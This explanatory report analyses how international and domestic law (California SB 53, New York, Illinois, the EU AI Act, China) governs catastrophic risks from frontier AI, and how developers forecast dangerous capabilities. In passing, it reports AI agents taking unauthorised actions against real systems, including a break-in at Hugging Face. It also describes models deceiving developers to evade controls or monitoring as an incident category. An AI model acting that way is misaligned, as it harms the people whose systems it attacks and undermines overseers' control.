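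But the draft is not binding. The International Law Commission recommended in August 2016 that the General Assembly turn the text into a treaty. The Assembly did not agree to study the idea in detail until 2021, when a resolution gave a working group of its legal committee four full days over two annual sessions to consider it (Institut de Droit International, 2023). In December 2024 the Assembly decided to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2027, but states have not yet agreed on one. The UN's conference papers include the Commission's 2016 text, apparently as a proposal from Mexico, so Article 9 could still be included, though the negotiators could weaken or drop it.

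Even the present wording would leave governments a great deal of freedom. A state could assess its risks from earthquakes and floods without mentioning AI, and claim to have complied. Negotiators could prevent this by stating that risk assessments must cover new technologies.

Some lawyers argue that states already have a customary duty to reduce disaster risk, and that Article 9 only codifies it. This is difficult to prove because states hesitated for a long time over a treaty, and they would have had less reason to hesitate if they believed they were already bound.

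### Harm that crosses a border

A virus engineered with the help of an AI model would spread beyond the country where the developer trained the model. Under international law, a state must use due diligence to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states, and it can breach this duty by failing to control a private company.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities, the state where an activity takes place should require prior authorisation, base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm, and notify states that may be affected. The articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm, so they suit frontier AI well. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, although parts of them reflect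 customary international law.

General international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, confirmed this in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Argentina had complained that Uruguay authorised two mills on the river that forms their border. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina as their river treaty required, but did not find that it had broken its duties to protect the river from pollution. Under the ruling, the assessment must come before the project begins, and monitoring must continue while it operates. The court left the content of the assessment to each state, however, so a government that applied the rule to AI could comply with a fairly undemanding assessment.

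In July 2025 the same court said in an advisory opinion on climate change that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is part of customary international law, and therefore binds even states outside the climate treaties. States must exercise due diligence, a standard the court called stringent here because the danger is so grave. What a state must do depends on its capabilities, the available science and the relevant international standards. States may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay. A state may also be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies.

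A government adviser could make a good case that frontier AI deserves similar treatment, but there are two objections. The first is that both decisions concern the environment, and the 2001 articles cover only harm that arises through an activity's physical consequences. That would include an epidemic or a flood after a cyberattack opens a dam, but probably not the theft of a country's tax records. The second is that a factory pollutes a river directly, whereas misuse of an AI model leads to harm only if a criminal decides to cause it. Foreseeable crime can be a reason for precautions, as it is when governments make laboratories lock up dangerous pathogens, but neither decision extends the duty of prevention to harm caused by criminals.

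### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues combine several of these ideas into an argument that states are already obliged to regulate AI's possible threat to human survival. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but it is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. It started with the environment and has since spread to chemicals, food safety and biotechnology.
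3. The principle can oblige states to act, as well as permit them to. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, for example, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. Under the right to life, states must protect people from private companies and from threats that no human controls. They must also protect people abroad from threats that arise on their territory.
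5. This protection covers threats that are uncertain or distant. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights, speaks of "reasonably foreseeable" threats, and has considered the dangers of rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.
6. States must therefore assess the threat from AI and regulate its development.

The article's conclusion leaves open what form the regulation should take, so a government could accept every premise and still not know whether to inspect, license or ban frontier models.

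The second premise is the most legally disputed, and the article's footnotes contain much of the case against it. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. In the deep-sea mining opinion, the judges saw only "a trend" towards precaution becoming custom. At least one scholar thinks the principle applies only to the environment, though according to a leading textbook there is a strong argument that it is already custom. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice refused to let precaution shift the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues would like AI developers to bear that burden, but concede that this reading lacks enough international support.

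The recent opinions treat precaution as part of due diligence, so a state that already has a duty to prevent some harm cannot use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The right to life may supply that duty. If it does, the argument for precaution hardly needs the stronger premise that it is also a free-standing principle.

Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, even though critics of AI regulation often cite him against precaution. He would still have governments choose the cheapest effective measures, which favours testing over a ban.

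### From known hazards to an unprecedented one

Premise 5, which moves from uncertain threats in general to human extinction, is harder to defend. The Strasbourg judges knew that methane can explode and that Tyrnauz had a history of mudslides. In the mudslide case, they tied the state's duty to clearly identifiable hazards, especially those that recur in a particular place. Even sea-level rise, the most distant threat in the argument, is predicted from measurements and well-tested physics. The case for human extinction through AI is not supported by past events or settled science.

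A nuclear case, *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), is closer to the AI problem. People living near a nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its licence, and the Strasbourg court found that they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger to themselves. They lost even though engineers understood nuclear accidents far better than anyone understands AI catastrophes. The UN Human Rights Committee is more generous to claimants, but its explicit endorsement of precaution concerns environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development.

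The argument is stronger for dangers that Druzin and colleagues discuss less. Epidemics and cyberattacks have already happened, and a government can describe how a model might make them easier. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no government could plausibly call an AI attack on outside computers unforeseeable. A danger can engage the right to life without threatening human survival. A court that would not rule on extinction might still ask why a ministry ignored evidence that a model helped people attack hospitals.

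### Foreign developers and missing courts

Human rights treaties bind states but place no direct legal duty on companies. A state can control a company on its own territory by passing a law, but it has much less power over one abroad. For a foreign victim, the question is whether the developer's home state owed them a duty.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that states can be responsible for significant harm to people abroad caused by activities on their territory. Druzin and colleagues think this clearly covers AI. The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), young Portuguese applicants complained about the effects of greenhouse gas emissions from dozens of European countries. The court rejected the complaint against every country except Portugal because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. It rejected the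 complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not first gone to Portuguese courts. A Portuguese person harmed by an AI model built in France would probably face the same jurisdictional obstacle in suing France.

A court is also unlikely to decide the question for the countries that matter most. The European Court could rule against Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, or France, where the developer Mistral is based, but it has no power over the United States or China. The United States has joined the global treaty on civil and political rights but does not allow individuals to bring complaints to the treaty's committee. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

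An advisory opinion might be more realistic. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, requested the one on climate change. The Assembly could ask what states owe one another when they host developers of dangerous AI. The answer would not bind anyone, but national courts and negotiators could use it. The Assembly would have to draft the request carefully, because an opinion confined to human extinction might leave out the cyberattacks and epidemics for which the legal case is stronger.

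### A state with a developer and a state with only users

In this example, the company in the virus trial has its headquarters in one European country, the host, and hospitals in another use its model. Both countries are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. The table separates duties that already bind them, duties that lawyers could argue for, and duties that exist only as recommendations. No court has yet applied any of these duties to a frontier model.

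| Status | Host country | User country |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Regulate activities that endanger life; act on real and immediate risks that it knows or ought to know of; investigate deaths | The same duties to people within its jurisdiction, through measures it can control |
| Arguable | Require an assessment of harm abroad before release; regulate against loss of control despite deep uncertainty | Restrict a foreign model before anyone has confirmed the danger |
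| Only recommended | Include AI in national disaster risk assessments and early warning systems; make developers prove safety before release | Include AI in national disaster risk assessments and early warning systems |

The host government can order the company to run a larger trial or delay the release. If it knows that the model gives serious help with making a virus and does nothing, it is in much the same position as Istanbul was after the methane report. It would have a better defence if it had required competent testing and the tests had found nothing.

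The user country cannot order a foreign company to do much, but it can restrict the model's sale, stop its own hospitals from using the model, tighten the screening of DNA orders and prepare for an outbreak. Druzin and colleagues cite a WTO ruling on asbestos under which a government may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority of scientists. This gives the user country a defence if the host objects to the sales restriction under trade law, but does not oblige it to impose one.

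If the user country's own laboratory discovers the danger first, the country can no longer claim it did not know, even if the host and the company dispute the result. It must protect its population as far as it reasonably can. But the model may still be on sale in a neighbouring country, and a virus made there could reach the user country's hospitals within days.

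## What current law requires of AI developers

International law leaves most details to individual countries, so a developer's specific duties come mainly from domestic law. By late 2026 the European Union, China and three American states had passed rules that cover frontier developers, though the New York and Illinois laws take effect in stages from January 2027. The American statutes and the EU's rules address much the same catastrophes, and differ mainly in how far they let the developer decide what level of safety is enough.

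### California

California's law was the first of the three American laws, and the other two copy long passages from it. The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

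A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier safety policy, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework". Such a policy commits the company to run certain evaluations and to apply certain safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. It must describe how the company handles ten matters, including setting thresholds, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, such as a model getting around human oversight.

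When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may publish this on the day of release, which gives others no time to prepare. If the developer only uses the model internally, it does not have to tell the public anything. But it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

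Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
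- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can occur before there is any harm.

Suppose the company with the virus trial is a large developer in California. Its result is not a critical safety incident, so the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. Several hundred employees already use the model, so the result may belong in the next quarterly summary. But the company could argue that it was testing what customers might do with the model and had not assessed internal use. If it releases the model, it must publish a summary of the result. It has to run a larger trial or delay the release only if its own policy requires it to.

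California law excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. The trial compared the model with a search engine, so it gave the company the evidence it needs to judge whether this exclusion applies.

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the Act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

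The emergency office may share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies. The Act does not expressly allow it to share the internal-use summaries, which it must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. A public health agency might therefore never learn of the virus result, even if the company reported it properly.

### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

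Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed a replacement that follows California's text closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its transparency and reporting sections omit the ban on unreasonable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the new maximum penalty for repeat violations as $3 million.

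The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is still somewhat stricter than California's law. A developer must describe its safety policy "in detail". It must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office may forward the summaries to other government bodies, so in the virus case it could alert the health department.

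Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in mid-2026. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The duty to have a safety policy begins a year later.

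From 1 January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

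The audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on safety policies and disclosure. An auditor could give a good report to a developer that faithfully followed a weak policy, without deciding whether the model is safe.

The Illinois and New York Acts both expressly rule out private lawsuits, and only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Victims of a disaster would therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

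### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. A company planning a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends.

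Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack.

A code of practice explains how to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, but Zhang and colleagues note that they must then demonstrate equivalent compliance another way. Signatories write a safety policy before putting a model on the market. The policy must set risk tiers that correspond to measurable capabilities, with at least one tier above anything current models can do, and estimate when the company might pass the highest tier. Signatories also run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life and normally give the AI Office a report on the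 model's risks and safeguards by release.

The code sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, which reduces the penalty that Wagner found in chemicals law for knowing about a danger.

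Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with the $1 million California could seek for a violation.

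The EU has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as education and the administration of justice. These duties will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The delay doesn't affect the duties of companies that provide systemic-risk models.

European law is weaker than California's on models that a company uses only internally. Its duties depend on the company placing a model on the market. According to the Act's preamble, they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If the virus company let its own researchers use the model but never planned to sell it, the company could argue that the EU's rules did not cover the model.

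Gardhouse and colleagues also object that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for AI agents. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stakes were tiny, but the failure is a reason to doubt that an evaluation in one setting will predict an agent's behaviour in another. The code's later evaluations would address this problem only if someone thinks to recreate the new setting.

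### China

China requires an official check before a model is released, which no American state does. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must register a public-facing generative AI model with regulators and pass a security assessment if the model could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately reliable.

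A recommended Chinese national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to test for, including content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and security and pay less attention to preventing catastrophes. The virus company could apparently pass without running its trial. Chinese officials had considered going further, since a February 2024 draft of these requirements mentioned self-replicating AI, malware, and biological and chemical weapons.

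China's emergency planning covers catastrophes more clearly. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that call for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of users' prompts and the model's answers. They are guidance, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring them.

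The guidelines use the four phases of China's general emergency law. In the virus case, the phases might work as follows:

1. In prevention and preparedness, the company decides which test result would be dangerous and what safeguards it would then apply.
2. In monitoring and early warning, it runs the trial, repeats it for later models and watches for users who ask about dangerous pathogens.
3. In response and rescue, it cuts off access and alerts the authorities if someone appears to be using the model to make a virus.
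4. In recovery and reconstruction, it investigates what went wrong, changes its safeguards and rehearses its response to a similar event.

Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies suit the first two phases. Setting thresholds and planning safeguards are forms of preparation, and repeated capability tests do for AI roughly what seismic monitoring does for earthquakes. China could therefore add these policies to its existing system. Regulators would register a model only if its developer had a safety policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic capabilities.

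The proposal is sensible, partly because voluntary commitments have worked poorly. Twenty companies signed a pledge from a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies. By December 2025, eight of them had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

The comparison with earthquake monitoring is weaker on communication, because a seismic agency exists to warn other people, whereas a company can run every test in its safety policy and keep the results to itself. Some Western policies promise to tell the government certain results. A Chinese version would need to make this a duty and name the recipient. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that safety policies depend on good tests and honest companies, and are less useful against dangers nobody has anticipated.

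Chinese authorities showed in early 2026 that they can act on a warning about AI. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misinterpret users' instructions and delete their emails or core business data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. They could control those organisations directly, but stopping private users who had already downloaded the software would have been harder.

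### The main rules side by side

| Law | Who is covered | What they assess, and when | Who receives the results | Deadline for incidents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks, before release and during the model's life | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
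| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, under the developer's own policy, when it decides on release or extensive internal use | The public at release; the emergency office for internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed policy | The public at release; the financial regulator for internal use | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
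| Illinois, SB 315 (policy and audits from 2028) | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | The public at release; the emergency management agency for internal use | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, 2023 measures and later standards | Providers of public-facing models that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Mainly content, fairness and reliability, before release | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Guidelines grade incidents by severity | No public release without registration |

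### The US federal government and the middle powers

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI, but its leading developers have made voluntary promises. At the Seoul summit, as Zhang and colleagues describe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others agreed to assess risks before release and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Such promises are legally binding only if a statute makes them so, as California's does for a large developer's own safety policy. No American law will require an outside audit of these policies until the Illinois duty begins in 2028.

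A December 2025 White House executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot simply cancel a state law, and Zhang and colleagues think overriding these statutes would generally take an act of Congress. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the states' own, all three states can let developers follow the federal rules instead.

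Outside the United States and China, many governments have written about advanced AI, but few have placed duties on the companies that build it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of these four topics, but only 22% of all the provisions found were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

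These figures are current as of 30 July 2026 and may soon change. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding obligations in the sample.

Countries without such laws might still benefit from stricter rules elsewhere. If a developer makes its model harder to misuse to satisfy the EU, it has little reason to build a less safe version for other markets. Documentation is easier to vary by market. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a company can give European customers full documentation and offer only the minimum elsewhere, because the model itself, which is the expensive part, stays the same. A country that relies on EU rules may therefore get the safer model without the accompanying warning.

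### Publishing a method and meeting a standard

California, New York and Illinois mostly require AI developers to publish how they judge safety, rather than to reach a level of safety that someone else has set. These states also require developers to follow the method they publish, but each developer writes its own.

California's law gives large developers a reason to make their promises vague. Suppose two of them each get the result of the virus trial. One has a policy that forbids release if a model gives a clear advantage over a search engine, and the other has promised only to "consider" such results "together with other relevant evidence". If both release their models, the first breaks the law, while the second complies as long as it has discussed the result, even briefly.

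California's law also lets a developer change its policy, including by dropping a safety commitment, but the developer must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

Publication still has some value because outsiders can compare policies, notice when one becomes weaker and ask why. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would risk breaking the law if it published a reassuring account of the virus trial that left out the bad result. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and building evidence for later regulation.

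Hochul's objection to New York's first text shows why lawmakers hesitate to go further. The standard was vague, and nobody could have said in advance whether the virus company's inconclusive result made the risk "unreasonable". But courts apply similarly vague standards when they decide whether a driver or a doctor was careless, and without the standard each developer decides what counts as reasonable. New York would have done better to keep the standard and let the new office issue guidance on it.

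The EU comes closer to a standard, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them. Signatories of the code commit to go ahead only if they find the remaining risks acceptable. They write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, and Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this much discretion could weaken the rules. The Commission can disagree with a company's judgement and order changes, but it needs people who can tell when a company is wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues think governments are struggling to pay for that expertise.

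China has a test that a model can fail, but it mostly covers dangers other than the catastrophic ones addressed by the American states, which don't set a result that a model must achieve. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring a specified test for the best-understood dangers, such as help with biological weapons, even before they agree on what result should stop a release. Such a requirement would have made the virus company run its trial, regardless of its own policy.

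### What the laws leave out

The American laws largely do not cover dangerous events that hurt nobody. If a thief stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would have no duty in any of the three states to report the theft as a critical safety incident. New York's first version would have covered the theft because, according to the National Law Review, it counted the theft or escape of weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model as incidents, with no mention of injury. The EU's code is also broader than the state laws, because it makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable within five days whether or not anyone is hurt.

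The omission matters because such events happen. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Under California's definition, a developer would usually have to report such an event only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, so a company could often lawfully choose not to disclose one.

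The laws also do not add up smaller harms. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident. If a model helped ten separate attackers who each killed 20 people, 200 people would die without any incident passing the threshold of 50. Schwab and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison of California's law with the EU's that found this gap. The comparison also found no duty to report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

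Size limits leave out other dangers. A specialised biological model may need far less than 10²⁶ operations, and it may not count as a general-purpose model. The American laws also seem not to cover a firm that retrains someone else's open-weight model, even if it removes the safeguards, unless the firm itself uses that much computation. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and said that more legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The EU is more flexible because the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, but it would first have to identify the model.

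The American laws also require little before training starts. New York and Illinois will forbid a large developer even to develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and need not mention what the model might be able to do. Europe's notification rule can apply before training ends, and the code calls for some evaluations during training. None of these laws requires a developer to have anyone approve a risk assessment before it begins a training run. By the time the virus company ran its trial, the model already existed and someone could have stolen it.

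## Forecasting dangerous capabilities before they exist

The virus company could have had more warning if it had made a forecast before it trained the model. A forecast is a dated, probabilistic statement about models that nobody has built yet, whereas a risk assessment concerns an existing model that testers can examine. A year before its trial, the company might have written: "There is a 30% chance that by December 2027 we will have a model that is much better than a search engine at helping people with some laboratory training to plan a dangerous virus." It would then have had time to recruit enough people for a larger trial, build filters and warn the health agency that such a model might be coming.

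The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that AI safety policies differ from traditional risk management because they must prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged.

Forecasting a capability is easier than forecasting a catastrophe. Testers can eventually check a capability forecast, for example by seeing whether a model helps people plan how to make a virus. The chance of an epidemic also depends on whether anyone wants to start one, whether they can get the materials and how quickly doctors notice.

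### How forecasters work

One way to forecast a model's capabilities is to extrapolate from smaller models. Developers train a series of small models, test each one, fit a curve relating the scores to the computation used in training, and extend the curve to the amount planned for the next model. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has drafted a sample policy in which a developer promises to use scaling laws to estimate how much computation its models would need to cross its capability thresholds.

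The choice of curve can affect a forecast more than the data do. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations completes 2% of the tasks in a virology test, and one trained with 10²⁵ completes 10%. If the next tenfold increase adds the same eight percentage points, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations will complete 18%. But success rates often follow an S-shaped curve, on which each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Here that factor is about 5.4, so the forecast is 38% at 10²⁶ operations and 77% at 10²⁷. Two results aren't enough to determine which curve is right. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by giving them tools or more time to reason, and a curve based only on training computation leaves out these gains.

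Another method tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. They repeat this for models released over several years and calculate how long this length takes to double. If it doubles every *d* months, growing from *L₀* to *L₁* takes *d* × log₂(*L₁*/*L₀*) months.

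METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a risk tier for cyberattacks at the point where a model can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer could estimate how soon its models will reach that tier. If its best model solves one-hour challenges at the same rate, the length of challenge its models can solve must double three times. That would take nine months if the length doubles every three months, and 21 months if it doubles every seven.

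Forecasters can also ask a panel of experts for probabilities and combine the answers, usually by taking the median. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was preparing such an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to inform AI policy. Experts can consider factors that no curve includes, such as a shortage of electricity or a new law. But they read much the same research, so they may agree only because they share the same assumptions.

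Scenario analysis doesn't require probabilities. Analysts describe, step by step, how events might unfold, then look for places to intervene. In the virus case, a person gets a plan from the model, orders DNA, grows the virus and releases it, and hospitals notice too late. A government could improve the screening of DNA orders without knowing how likely the first step is. However, detail can make a scenario seem more probable than it is. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of happening as written.

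### What the EU asks developers to forecast

The EU's code of practice contains the clearest forecasting requirement for developers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to estimate, for each systemic risk for which they have defined tiers, when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. Signatories must justify the estimate and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

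The estimate is part of the company's safety policy, and the company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of that policy within five business days of its confirmation. Zhang and colleagues think this lets authorities plan their response in advance. Once a model is on the market, signatories must review the policy at least every 12 months and consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the following 12 months. They must also make their best efforts after release to gather information that would improve the estimates.

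Under the code, a company that can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable must take measures to keep them acceptable before it proceeds. This rule is good policy because some safeguards take months to build, but it also gives the company a reason to forecast a later date than it expects.

The code does not prescribe a format, but METR (2025) gives a simple one in an earlier version of its example policy. The company fills in the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the next tier, then gives its reasons. Suppose the virus company answers four, 14 and 40 months, and it needs six months to build adequate filters. If it looked only at the middle figure, it could wait eight months before starting work. But the 10% figure means there is at least a 10% chance that the model will pass the tier before the filters are ready, so the company should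 start now.

In early 2026, a taskforce of companies that had signed the code discussed how to combine their estimates into an industry-wide view, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

Other rules are less demanding. The American state laws don't require an estimate of when a model will pass a threshold. In China, a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI recommends using scaling laws to predict a model's capabilities before development starts, according to Zhang and colleagues.

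Some developers doubt that they can plan tests very far ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Yet one of its thresholds relies on a forecast. The company will treat AI research as dangerously automated if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise have had. Someone therefore has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. If a combined measure of computation and efficiency would normally have grown ninefold in a year, double the rate would mean 81-fold growth, which is two years' normal growth in one (9 × 9).

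### What governments forecast

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They asked RAND, a research organisation that works for the US government, for help. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and considers whether each risk is likely to change in the next decade.

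Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed six catastrophic dangers. They give an annual probability of about 1 in 15,000 for the largest volcanic eruptions but none for an AI catastrophe, whose likelihood they call "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of AI risk, and doubted that asking experts would help with such a new risk. They also thought that a single number for each danger would obscure more than it clarified. They used scenarios instead, and asked the same questions about all six dangers.

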